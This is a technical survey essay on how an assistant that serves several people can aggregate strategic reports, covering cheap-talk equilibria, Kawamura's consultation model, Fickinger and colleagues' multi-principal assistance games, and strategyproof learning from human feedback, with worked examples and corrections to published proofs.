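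$$\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2=(\theta-\tfrac12)^2+\tfrac14,$$

which is 1/4 more than a room at 1/2 would cost them, whatever θ is. A better first hour saves at most 1/4. So if the first hour counts for no more than the rest of the day, everyone leaves their heater at 1/2. The assistant then learns nothing, 1/2 is its best setting, and it never has to toss the coin. All the conditions for a Bayes–Nash equilibrium hold, yet the assistant would never carry out the threat, because 1/2 is better for everyone than the coin.

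Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out by requiring the best reply to unexpected actions too. At the dial, if $r_1$ and $r_2$ are what the assistant sees and μ is its belief, that means

$$\pi_A(r_1,r_2)=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\theta_1\mid r_1]+\mathbb{E}_\mu[\theta_2\mid r_2]\big).$$

Whatever the assistant believes, tossing a coin is never its best reply. But its beliefs after an unexpected action are still unrestricted, so it could take a heater set to 0.9 as proof that the heater's owner wants 0 and, if it knows nothing about the other person, set the room to 1/4.

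When people only send reports, and sending a report does not itself make anyone better or worse off, Bayes–Nash and perfect Bayesian equilibrium allow the same results at the dial. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course, the assistant can read any unexpected report as if it were one of the usual ones, so nobody gains anything new by sending it. Threats matter only where people's actions themselves make someone better or worse off, as with the heaters and most demonstrations.

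### What people can tell an assistant that isn't bound

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that can't be verified and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Suppose the assistant setting the dial starts by believing both reports and taking their mean. People respond by exaggerating, and someone who wants 0.6 reports 0.7. An assistant that knows this treats 0.7 as 0.6, so the plain mean of the reports is no longer its best reply. Once it corrects for the exaggeration, the same person reports 0.9, and after one more correction, practically 1.

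No change of language would make people fully honest. If a code told the assistant both ideal points exactly, the assistant would set the dial to their mean, and a person who wants 0.6 would do best to send the code for 0.7, just as under the mean rule. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, proves that full honesty is impossible for any group of two or more. His model has the same dial, with n people and a benevolent decision maker who, in his word, acts as a "player".

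People can still communicate, but less precisely. With a squared loss, a person cares about the expected position of the dial and its variance, and their own report doesn't affect the variance. A report $r$ leads to an expected dial position of $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid r]+\tfrac14$. Each person picks the report that brings this closest to their ideal point, so the people who send the same report have ideal points that form an interval, and the assistant in effect learns only which interval a person is in.

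Let the intervals have cut points $0=a_0<a_1<\dots<a_J=1$. Someone exactly at $a_j$ has to be indifferent between the reports on either side, which means that the two expected dials are equally far from $a_j$, one below and one above:

$$a_j-\Big(\frac{a_{j-1}+a_j}{4}+\frac14\Big)=\Big(\frac{a_j+a_{j+1}}{4}+\frac14\Big)-a_j .$$

Rearranged, this is

$$a_{j+1}-6a_j+a_{j-1}=-2 .$$

With two intervals, the ends are 0 and 1, so the condition is $1-6a_1=-2$ and the cut is at 1/2. With three intervals, $a_2=1-a_1$ by symmetry, so the condition is $1-7a_1=-2$ and the cuts are at 3/7 and 4/7.

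The excess loss can be calculated from the intervals. The assistant makes an independent error about each person, and it misses the mean of the two ideal points by half the sum of these errors. If each error has variance V, the excess loss is $2\cdot\tfrac14(V+V)=V$. For a uniform type, V is the sum of the cubes of the interval lengths, divided by 12. The cut points agree with Kawamura's general formulas, and the losses again come from direct calculation.

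| Reports in use | Cut points | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignored) | none | 1/12 ≈ 0.08333 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/48 ≈ 0.02083 |
| 3 | 3/7, 4/7 | 0.01336 |
| 4 | 5/12, 1/2, 7/12 | 0.01215 |
| 5 | 17/41, 20/41, 21/41, 24/41 | 0.01195 |
| Infinitely many | 0.414, 0.485, 0.497 … and their mirror images | 1/84 ≈ 0.01190 |

There is an equilibrium for every finite number of intervals, and one with infinitely many. If $x_j=a_j-\tfrac12$ is the distance of a cut point from the middle, the condition becomes $x_{j+1}-6x_j+x_{j-1}=0$, and one solution shrinks by a factor of $3+2\sqrt2$, about 5.83, at every step. The outermost interval on each side has length $\sqrt2-1$, and each interval further in is shorter by the same factor. The cubes of all the lengths add up to 1/7, and dividing by 12 gives 1/84.

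The intervals get shorter near 1/2 because the assistant and person 1 disagree less there. An assistant that knew person 1's ideal point but not person 2's would aim, on average, for $\theta_1/2+1/4$, while person 1 wants $\theta_1$. The gap is $\theta_1/2-1/4$, which is zero at 1/2 and largest at the ends. So people with ideal points near 1/2 can report them precisely, while everyone with an ideal point above about 0.59 sends the same report.

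Two people who both want 0.6 do badly. With two reports in use, both say "high" and the dial goes to 3/4. With infinitely many, both are in the top interval and the dial goes to 0.79. The planner also overshot for this pair, but it knew they wanted 0.6. The strategic assistant overshoots because it can't tell whether they want 0.6 or 0.9. If it could, it would set the dial to 0.6, and then people who wanted 0.55 would also claim to want 0.6.

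The revelation principle can't be used here either, because it depends on commitment. According to Kawamura, Bester and Strausz showed that their version of the principle, for a designer with limited commitment, doesn't extend to cheap talk with several senders. An analyst has to find the equilibria directly, as above.

All of this assumes a single round of simultaneous reports. Kawamura mentions work by Carrasco and Fuchs on a similar game with two people, in which a simple multi-step rule reaches the optimal outcome even though a utilitarian decision maker can't commit to it. The table therefore shows the losses from lacking commitment in this one format, and a better-designed conversation might lower them.

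### Why consultations end in yes or no

The interval result goes back to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows a number that a receiver would like to know, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. The sender wants a different action from the one the receiver would choose. They showed that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the number lies in. The theorem was correct, but their proof that such equilibria exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021).

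In the textbook version, the sender always wants the action to be higher than the receiver does by a fixed amount b. Wolitzky derives the condition $a_{j+1}=2a_j-a_{j-1}+4b$ for a uniform type, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Only finitely many intervals fit between 0 and 1, and fewer fit when b is larger. The dial behaves differently because the conflict changes direction in the middle. People who want it warm overstate their preferred setting, people who want it cool understate it, and someone at 1/2 has no conflict with the assistant.

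Kawamura's contribution is to work out what happens as the group grows. People exaggerate more in larger groups, as they do under the mean rule, and with n people the condition for the cut points becomes

$$a_{j+1}-(4n-2)a_j+a_{j-1}=2-2n .$$

The cuts move towards 1/2 as n increases. Kawamura works out an example with a five-option questionnaire, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". His formulas imply that 83 per cent of people tick one of the two extreme options in a group of two, and 97 per cent in a group of ten. In a group of ten, everyone with an ideal point above 0.513 ticks "strongly agree", so the assistant reads that answer as about 0.76 rather than close to 1.

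The cut at 1/2, by contrast, works for a group of any size. A person who can only say yes or no has no way of overstating how strongly they feel, and the finer equilibria are hardly better once the group is large. The excess loss in the finest one comes to

$$\frac{n-1}{12(4n-1)},$$

which is zero for one person, 1/84 for two and 1/52 for ten. The yes-or-no equilibrium has an excess of 1/48 whatever n is. Moving from two reports to infinitely many removes 43 per cent of the loss for two people and about 8 per cent for ten. Kawamura offers this as a reason why referendums and consultations so often ask yes-or-no questions about matters of degree, and he returned to the question in *A Model of Public Consultation*, an article of 2011 in the *Economic Journal*.

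*Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews*, a short summary of the 2011 article and a later one, applies the idea to online ratings. Reviews on five-star scales cluster at one star and five stars, as the theory predicts, and YouTube replaced its five stars with Like and Dislike. These observations fit the model but don't test it. People with middling opinions may not bother to write reviews, which would produce the same clustering without any exaggeration.

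Kawamura points out a problem with the large-group result. If the assistant knows the distribution that ideal points come from, the average in a large group is close to 1/2 anyway, so the assistant could set the dial well without asking. Consultation matters most when the assistant doesn't know what the group is like, so he also studies a group whose range of preferences is uncertain. Full honesty is still impossible there, and the yes-or-no equilibrium still exists. He couldn't solve for the finer equilibria, so this work doesn't show how much the assistant loses by relying on yes-or-no answers in that case.

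### Users who want a shifted answer

So far, the only source of conflict has been that two people share a dial. A person may also want something different from what the assistant counts as good for them, and this conflict can arise even with only one user.

Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, model a machine-learning system (the learner) and its user as strategic players. The user holds a private dataset and may report any version of it, and the learner then chooses a model. In the simplest case the model is a single number. The learner's ideal number is the one that best fits the true data, the user's is that number plus b, and both have squared losses. One of their examples is loan scoring, where the user wants more generous scores. They point out that only the gap between the two ideals matters, so the analysis applies equally to a system whose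 owner has biased it against the user.

An equilibrium in which the learner ignores the report always exists. If the best-fitting number is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which the report makes a difference exactly when b is below 1/4. The largest possible number of intervals is the largest n with $2bn(n-1)<1$, and the cut points are

$$t_i=\frac{i}{n}-2b\,i(n-i).$$

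For b = 0.02 this gives five intervals, with cuts at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. For b = 0.1 it gives only two, with a cut at 0.3. A gap that is small relative to the range of possible answers can therefore reduce the conversation to one bit.

When there is more than one parameter, the user and the learner may disagree in only one direction. If the part they disagree about is statistically independent of the rest, the user can report the rest exactly and be vague only about that part. For general distributions, finding the user's best report is NP-hard.

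Aryal and colleagues tested their algorithms on four datasets with two standard types of learner, comparing their computed report with one that the learner ignores. When they varied the size of the bias, the user did better on average with the computed report in all eight combinations of dataset and learner, though in several the spread across trials was much larger than the gain. When they added noise to the learning process, results were mixed, and the user did worse on the census data. No human users took part, so the tests bear on whether one can compute such equilibria at a useful scale, not on whether people play them.

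The two sources of conflict can partly cancel out. Kawamura adds a known personal bias b to his model, so that a person wants the dial at θ + b while the decision maker counts only θ. The yes-or-no equilibrium then exists for b up to $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{4n}$, which is the same 1/4 as above for one person and 3/8 for two. Suppose someone wants the room 0.3 warmer than the assistant thinks is good for them. Alone with the assistant, they can tell it nothing useful, because they would claim to want the maximum whatever their θ. If they share the dial with a colleague who has no such bias, they can credibly report "low" when θ is below 0.1. The assistant now responds only weakly to each person and keeps the dial near the middle, so people at the bottom of the range have a reason to push it down despite their upward bias.

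### Which equilibrium

The model's main weakness is that it allows many equilibria. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, which economists call babbling. If the assistant ignores reports, people may as well type anything, and if people type anything, the assistant is right to ignore them. In the dial example, babbling has an excess loss of 1/12, seven times the 1/84 of the best equilibrium, but the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

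The table above also understates the number of equilibria, because it assumes that both people use the same intervals, which they don't have to do. The average of what the assistant infers about person 2 is 1/2 however much person 2 reveals, so person 1's cut points don't depend on person 2's. There is therefore an equilibrium in which person 1 uses infinitely many reports and the assistant ignores person 2. The excess loss is 1/21. Person 1's expected loss is about 0.030 and person 2's is about 0.101, more than the 0.083 person 2 would lose if the assistant ignored both. The assistant weights the two people's payoffs equally throughout, and its reply is optimal given what they tell it.

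Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain conditions, the equilibrium with the most intervals is better for both sides before the sender learns their type, and they suggest that the parties might therefore settle on it. Kawamura proves the same ranking for the dial with n people. But people at a dial already know their own types. Someone who wants exactly 1/2 gets it when the assistant ignores everyone, and anything the others communicate can only move the dial away. Everyone with an ideal point between 3/8 and 5/8, a quarter of the population, prefers babbling to the yes-or-no equilibrium and so has no reason to help establish the better convention.

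Theorists have looked for tests that would single out one equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a 2008 test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for the case in which the sender always wants a higher action. No other type would want to be mistaken for the lowest type, so an equilibrium is suspect if a sender of the lowest type would gain from being able to prove their type. In the uniform case with squared losses, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. The test doesn't carry over to the dial. In every equilibrium, someone who wants 0 would gain from proving it, but people who want 0.2 would also like the assistant to believe they want 0. Only the person who wants 1/2 has no reason to mislead the assistant. Applying the test to that person eliminates the equilibria with an even number of reports and keeps those with an odd number, including babbling, which has a single report.

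A slight dislike of lying does better at ruling out babbling. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies a version of the Crawford–Sobel model in which people can also send messages that are costly to falsify, and lets the cost shrink towards zero. At the dial, if the assistant ignores reports, a person who dislikes lying even a little reports the truth. The assistant would then gain by using the reports, so babbling is no longer an equilibrium. This leaves open which of the informative equilibria people would reach.

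The dial is easy because everything about it lies on a line, but an assistant cannot in general just compute the best equilibrium and propose it. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that even approximating the welfare-maximising equilibrium is NP-hard with one sender and finitely many states and actions.

Alternatively, the way the parties adapt to each other may decide the outcome. In each of three experiments, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had 20 people play a continuous game against a machine. Each person moved a mouse to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible, while the machine adjusted its own hidden action to serve its own objective. When the machine adapted slowly, play settled near the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted fast, play settled at the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human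 as leader, which was better for the human. In another experiment, the machine adjusted the slope of its policy instead of its action and reached its own optimum, which left the human worse off. The designer's choice of learning algorithm determined the outcome, and people responded close to optimally each time. The machine's objective wasn't to help the person, though, and the experiments moved play between different kinds of equilibrium, whereas the difficulty at the dial is that there are many equilibria of the same kind.

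A designer has a simpler option, which is to limit the interface. If it has only two buttons, "warmer" and "cooler", each person can choose between only two reports, and the labels suggest what they mean. Very little is lost by this when there are ten people. But the interface doesn't commit the assistant to any rule for setting the dial, so the assistant can still ignore one colleague's button, and that colleague can still press it at random because the assistant ignores it.

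## What the papers on multi-principal assistance assume

The term "multi-principal assistance game" comes from two workshop papers by Fickinger and colleagues, from July and December 2020. In both, they summarise the game as one in which the people act first and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of the people's payoffs. Taken literally, this describes a strategic assistant, but the theorems in both papers are about a committed one.

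### A fixed map from demonstrations to behaviour

In the July model, N people and one robot share a world whose workings everyone knows. Person h has a private reward function $R_h$, which the robot does not know. Each person gives the robot one or more trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and a rule g turns all the trajectories into a policy for the robot. If $V_h$ measures how good a piece of behaviour is for person h, that person's payoff is

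$$U_h=\alpha_h\,V_h(\text{own demonstrations})+(1-\alpha_h)\,V_h(\text{robot's policy}).$$

The weight $\alpha_h$ rises with the number of demonstrations and falls with the number of times the robot acts afterwards.

Once g and the weights are fixed, the people play a game among themselves. Fickinger and colleagues ask whether g is straightforward, meaning that every person has a dominant strategy. If it is, a person needs to know only g, the weights and their own rewards to choose a strategy. The robot has no condition to satisfy because it isn't a player.

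A theorem in the July paper comes close to treating the assistant as a strategic player. Suppose the robot uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to get a probability distribution over each person's rewards. It then maximises expected welfare by adding up the rewards, averaging over the distribution and choosing the best policy for the result. This is the best-reply condition for a strategic assistant, but it holds only if the distribution is right. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people demonstrate what they like, and the rest of the paper is about people who have reason not to. In an equilibrium the robot would correct for the lies and the people would respond to the correction, as happens with the intervals at the dial. Both papers instead work out how a person would best respond to a robot that goes on believing the demonstrations.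 Such a robot follows a fixed rule, even if nobody meant it as a commitment.

The December model starts without the weight on demonstrations. Each person i gives one trajectory $\tau_i$ and wants the robot's trajectory, $g(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)$, to score well under $R_i$. Again g is given in advance, and the question is whether people have dominant strategies.

### Gibbard's theorem

For most rules the answer is no, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out all but dictatorships among deterministic rules with at least three possible outcomes. In 1978 Allan Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. As Fickinger and colleagues apply it, the people's demonstrations are the strategies and the robot's trajectories are the outcomes. Any straightforward rule must then be a lottery over rules of two kinds:

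- duple rules, under which only two robot trajectories are possible;
- unilateral rules, under which one person alone picks from a set of lotteries over trajectories.

The theorem covers only trajectories that are dominant for more than a few unusual combinations of payoffs. In July, both versions of the theorem were applied to the case where $\alpha$ is small enough that demonstrations matter little in themselves.

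The median rule resists manipulation at the dial because each person's payoff there has a single peak. Fickinger and colleagues don't think an assistant can count on that, since real tasks often have several good solutions with bad ones in between. They also rule out payments between the people and the system. It isn't safe to assume that lying is too hard to work out either, because both papers include a method that quickly computes a misleading demonstration for someone who knows what the others have shown.

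They conclude that none of the straightforward rules is acceptable, which seems too strong. For example, the assistant could pick one person at random and do what that person likes best, which is a lottery over unilateral rules. This treats everyone alike, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences, but it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

### When a lie costs enough

The main positive result in December depends on the fact that a demonstration is often real work with real results. Someone who arranges a kitchen badly to mislead a robot has to use that kitchen. Person i now chooses the trajectory that maximises

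$$\beta R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\big),$$

where β is the weight on the demonstration's own consequences. Rewards are whole numbers, and M is the largest reward for any single action in any state. Fickinger and colleagues state that if β > M, every rule is straightforward. They call a game collegial when the people earn enough of the reward through their own actions.

The result holds because a person who shows any trajectory other than their best loses at least 1 in reward, and so at least β. Lying can gain them at most the difference between the best and worst things the robot might do. If β is larger than that difference, lying never benefits them.

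But that difference concerns whole trajectories, while M bounds a single step. Suppose a demonstration has ten steps, and at each step person 1 chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. Then M = 1, and β = 2 should be enough. Suppose also that the robot follows a rule that makes its own ten steps either all worth 1 to person 1 or all worth 0. If person 2 shows x, the robot takes the steps worth 1 only when person 1 chose the action worth 0 exactly once. If person 2 shows y, it takes them only when person 1 never chose the action worth 0.

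| Person 1's demonstration | Person 2 shows x | Person 2 shows y |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| One slip | 18 + 10 = 28 | 18 + 0 = 18 |

Person 1's best demonstration depends on person 2, so the rule isn't straightforward. The result holds only if M bounds the return of a whole trajectory, which here is 10.

The version for rewards that aren't whole numbers has the same problem, and it also uses the wrong gap. It requires β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between the best single-step reward and any lower one. The total rewards of two trajectories can differ by much less than any two single-step rewards do, so γ should be the gap between a person's best trajectory and the next best. If chance affects how a demonstration turns out, the version for whole numbers needs this correction too, because expected returns need not be whole numbers.

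A separate difficulty arises when a person has more than one favourite. Suppose three people vote by demonstration among three options, the option shown most often wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. One person values the options at 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the other two show options 1 and 3, this person should show option 1, which then wins. If the others show 2 and 3, the person should show option 2. Neither choice is dominant, and changing β doesn't help because the person values the two demonstrations equally. So when β is large enough, everybody shows one of their favourites, but they have a dominant strategy only if the favourite is unique. When they do have one, it is dominant under every rule, including the one a strategic assistant would follow, which is relevant to the value of commitment.

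The corrected condition is hard to meet. If the robot can do whatever a person can do, the difference between its best and worst trajectories is at least as large as the difference between a person's best and next best. So β must at least exceed 1, and people must care more about the demonstration than about everything the robot does afterwards. An assistant that watches for a day and then works for a year is far from meeting this condition.

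A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues calculate the share of possible preferences for which a person might gain by lying in the three-way vote, when each person's payoffs sum to 1. The share is 1/3 for β = 0 and 1/9 for β = 1. Write a for the value of a person's first choice and b for the value of the second. A lie pays only when the other two people show the second and third choices. Honesty then produces a three-way tie worth 1/3, while showing the second choice gets b. The lie therefore pays when

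$$b-\tfrac13>\beta(a-b).$$

Working out the area gives a share of $\frac{1}{3(1+2\beta)}$, which matches both of their December figures. The share never reaches zero, because some people always have two nearly equal favourites. In July they put the share that voting by demonstration protects at 1/9, but this calculation gives 2/9, which agrees with their December result.

The dial behaves in a similar way. Let each colleague have a desk heater that counts β times as much as the room, and let the assistant set the room to the average of the two heaters. In equilibrium a person with ideal point θ overshoots by

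$$\frac{\theta-\tfrac12}{4\beta+1},$$

unless the heater is already at its limit. Someone who wants 0.6 sets the heater to 0.7 when β is 0 and to 0.62 when β is 1. No finite β makes people fully honest, because ideal points vary continuously and a tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing.

The July paper has an earlier form of the result, in which people take turns choosing among options, T turns each, and then the robot acts once. A person who picks something other than a favourite in more than half of their turns loses more than (T/2)Δ, where Δ is the gap in value between the favourite and the next best option. The robot's action can give them at most u, the value of the favourite, so this strategy is worse than an honest one if T > 2u/Δ. For someone with payoffs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, T must be at least seven.

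This argument also has a gap. In the July model, people see one another's choices, and each person's payoff includes what the others pick. A colleague could pick your favourite whenever you have just picked your second choice, and your least favourite otherwise. You would then get 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 from each lie and 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 from each honest turn, so lying is better however many turns there are. Nobody is likely to behave this way, but a dominance claim has to hold against every strategy the others might use. The argument works if people choose without seeing each other's choices.

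To illustrate how lying can hurt the liar, Fickinger and colleagues use Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist remarks in under a day. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. That is probably true, but the theorem doesn't quite cover it. In the theorem, the same reward function $R_i$ scores the demonstration and the robot's behaviour, so lying hurts people only because they have to act against what they really want. At work, people can also be hurt by showing what they really want, if their employer would dislike it. An assistant that learned from work accounts would get polite demonstrations, some of them dishonest.

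### Honest first choices can hide the best option

Honesty doesn't guarantee a good result, even for a robot that believes what it sees. In December Fickinger and colleagues gave a small example with two people and three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Person 1 honestly shows option 1 and person 2 honestly shows option 3. These demonstrations don't reveal that option 2 has the highest total, because two people who value option 2 at zero would give the same ones. A Bayesian robot that starts by believing every set of payoffs summing to 1 is equally likely wouldn't find option 2 either. After the two demonstrations, it would expect a total of about 0.81 from option 1 or option 3 and 0.39 from option 2.

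This can't happen with one person. Fickinger and colleagues show that a robot that watches a single accurate person for a while and then picks that person's choice loses nothing afterwards. With several people, for some payoffs, it loses a fixed amount in every later round. So a robot that sums payoffs needs to know more than each person's favourite, and people need a reason to show it more.

### The rule that pays only for new choices

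Fickinger and colleagues designed a rule that gives them one. There are m options and up to m rounds.

1. In each round, every person in turn chooses an option.
2. If the person hasn't chosen that option before, the robot lets them have its payoff and adds 1/t to the option's score, where t is the number of the round. If they have chosen it before, they get nothing and the score doesn't change.
3. After each round the robot may stop, with a fixed probability, and pick one of the m options uniformly at random.
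4. If it reaches the end, it picks an option with probability proportional to its score.

A person who keeps choosing their favourite gains nothing after the first round, so they do better to choose their second choice next and then their third. The order matters because the robot may stop early and because people prefer earlier rewards. With three options, the chance of stopping after a round is about 0.21. Choosing an option worth 0.6 before one worth 0.4 is therefore worth about 0.04 more than the reverse order, even to a perfectly patient person. The robot thus learns each person's ranking.

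The scores come from voting theory. *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, studies rules that use people's rankings of the options but not the strength of their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues measure their own rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total payoff to the expected total the rule achieves. They report a distortion of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$.

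If each person's payoffs sum to 1, an option that someone ranks in place t is worth at most 1/t to them, so no option's total payoff exceeds its score. The scores add up to $NH_m$, where $H_m = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$. If the best option has a high score, the score lottery picks it often enough. If it has a low score, its total payoff is also low, and a uniformly random pick does reasonably well by comparison. Using each lottery with probability one half gives a distortion of at most $2\sqrt{mH_m}$. Voting theorists have proved that, for such payoffs, no truthful rule that uses only rankings can do better than order $\sqrt{m\log m}$. A uniformly random pick alone has a distortion of at most m, so the $2\sqrt{mH_m}$ bound improves on this only when there are at least 13 options.

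The argument needs the scores to determine the outcome about half the time, and the two papers give different probabilities for the random pick after each round. In December it is $1-2^{-1/m}$, so the chance of completing all m rounds without a random pick is $(2^{-1/m})^m$, which is exactly one half. In July it is $2^{-1/m}$. With three options, the process would then stop after each round with probability 0.79, and the scores would determine the outcome less than 1 per cent of the time. With ten options, they would do so about twice in a trillion runs. People would in effect have no influence under the July rule, and its distortion would be close to m, so the December figure is the one consistent with the argument.

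Step 2 also has a small loophole. In the example, person 1 values option 3 at zero, so they lose nothing by repeating option 1 in the last round instead of showing option 3, and this keeps option 3's score down. The robot could close the loophole by giving any option that a person leaves out the score it would have had in last place.

With that repair, the score lottery is the same as drawing a person at random and taking their t-th choice with probability proportional to 1/t. It is therefore one of Gibbard's lotteries over unilateral rules, so his theorem still applies to it. In the example, it picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, for an expected total of about 0.65, only slightly better than the 0.6 from following someone's first choice.

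The rule depends on commitment at every step. A robot that maximized total payoff would have no reason to withhold the payoff when person 1 chooses option 1 again in the last round, since withholding it only makes person 1 worse off. It would not stop and choose at random when it already had some of the rankings. At the end, it would choose the option with the highest expected total instead of holding a lottery.

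If people expect this, they stop being honest. Suppose person 1 ranks the options 1, 2, 3 and person 2 ranks them 2, 1, 3. Under the same uniform prior, a first choice is worth 11/18 on average, a second choice 5/18 and a third 2/18. Options 1 and 2 tie, so person 1, whose payoffs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, expects 0.5. But if person 1 shows the ranking 1, 3, 2 instead, the robot calculates a total of 16/18 for option 1 and 13/18 for option 2, and chooses option 1. Without random stopping, a patient person loses nothing by collecting the 0.4 a round later, so the lie raises person 1's expected payoff from the robot's choice from 0.5 to 0.6. The December bound therefore applies to a committed assistant, even though the same paper's summary describes a robot that simply acts to maximise the total.

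### Feedback from many people

Training a language model on comparisons from many people (labellers) raises the same issues. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats labellers as strategic once they understand the procedure. It lists as an open problem how to design incentives, sampling and aggregation together so that labellers and users can't steer a model.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a setup much like that of Fickinger and colleagues. Each of k labellers has a private payoff that is linear in known features of a response, and each labels a fixed set of n pairs. A labeller may label as if they had different preferences. The training procedure is fixed, and the question is whether it is strategyproof.

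One paper gives an example of how existing methods fail. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). With honest labels, a method that maximises total payoff picks a, and each labeller gets 1/2. If labeller 1 labels as if they also disliked the second feature, the reported preferences on that feature cancel out and the method picks b, which gives labeller 1 3/4 and labeller 2 nothing. The paper also proves that in bad cases one strategic labeller can ruin the result almost completely.

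Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's result to prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof procedure serving k people gets at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. If payoffs can't be negative, this worst case must involve at least k options, because picking uniformly at random among m options gets at least 1/m of the best possible welfare on average. The limit is therefore consistent with the distortion bound above, which depends on the number of options and not on the number of people.

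To do better, they assume that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The example breaks this assumption, since getting more of the first feature requires giving up the second. When the assumption holds, they estimate each labeller's preferences, allow for estimation error, take the median estimate for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable median. This is like using the dial's median rule once for each feature. The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can shift the median in ways that a labeller might exploit. The labeller's possible gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

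With d features, k labellers and n comparisons per labeller, the welfare loss is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$. The second term grows with the number of labellers unless the number of comparisons per labeller grows with its square. The first term assumes that the median approaches the mean as the group grows, which happens if preferences are spread evenly around their centre. If 70 per cent of labellers don't care about a feature and 30 per cent care a great deal, the median ignores the feature however many labellers there are. As in the dial example, an assistant free to reconsider would then switch to the mean, and labellers would go back to exaggerating.

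Researchers disagree about whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is open to manipulation, mostly because they mean different versions of it. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that samples its responses with the probabilities it has learned. If labellers always choose the response they prefer, and the training questions resemble the ones in use, this is equivalent to picking a labeller at random for each question and following that labeller's choice, so nobody gains by lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a model trained to give only the response with the highest score. That amounts to the Borda rule, which scores a response by how many others each person ranks below it, and a person can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last. The difference also matters for commitment, because a welfare-maximising assistant would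 move from the first version to the second, which is open to lying. If 60 per cent prefer one of two responses and everyone cares equally, always giving that response produces more welfare than giving it 60 per cent of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues have the designer fix each person's weight in the lottery before any reports arrive. Honesty is then a dominant strategy even for people who don't know the weights. But they prove that the welfare from such a lottery can be an arbitrarily small share of the best possible when a few people care intensely and most people mildly want the opposite. The loss was much smaller on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They estimated it from preferences fitted to recorded answers, not from people acting under the rule.

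Kim and colleagues limit how much a group can gain by lying, without asking whether individuals want to lie. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the population, then whatever it reports, its favourite response gets a probability of at most $\gamma_1 w+\gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$. With $\gamma_1=1$, the strictest limit, a fifth of the population cannot push its favourite above 20 per cent. A random dictatorship meets this limit, but they show that no procedure can carry one out from pooled comparisons alone. Suppose half the people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Now suppose instead that half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every comparison splits evenly in both cases, but A is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. Their own method estimates which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and keeps its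 probabilities close to those shares.

### No strategic assistant among several people

No paper on assistance games seems to make the assistant a Bayes–Nash player among several people with conflicting preferences. Several come close. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues train is a best response, but only to one person with a fixed policy. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) has many users with private information, and the assistant's predictions affect what they do. It includes a theorem that if the predictions come true once everyone has responded to them, the users are playing a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. But that equilibrium is among the users, and the assistant supplies the forecast. Kawamura's work on public consultation has both the conflict and a benevolent player who can't commit, though his player is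 a human official and the people only send messages. The papers that do concern assistants for several people all hold the assistant to a rule:

| Paper | Who commits | People's solution concept | What people must know | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickinger and colleagues, July 2020 | Designer, to a map from demonstrations to the robot's policy | Dominant strategies | The rule, their own payoffs, how many turns they get | With enough turns, people mostly pick a favourite, if they can't react to one another |
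| Fickinger and colleagues, December 2020 | Designer, to a map from demonstrations to the robot's trajectory | Dominant strategies | The rule, their own payoffs, β | Honest demonstrations if β exceeds the corrected bound and favourites are unique; for the rule that pays for new choices, distortion of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Designer, to a training procedure | Approximately dominant strategies | Their own preferences | Little to gain by lying, and a small welfare loss with many labellers and much data, if features can vary independently |
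| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Designer, to weights in a lottery or a vote on each question | Dominant strategies | Their own preferences, but not the weights | Nothing to gain by lying; no floor on the lottery's share of the best welfare |
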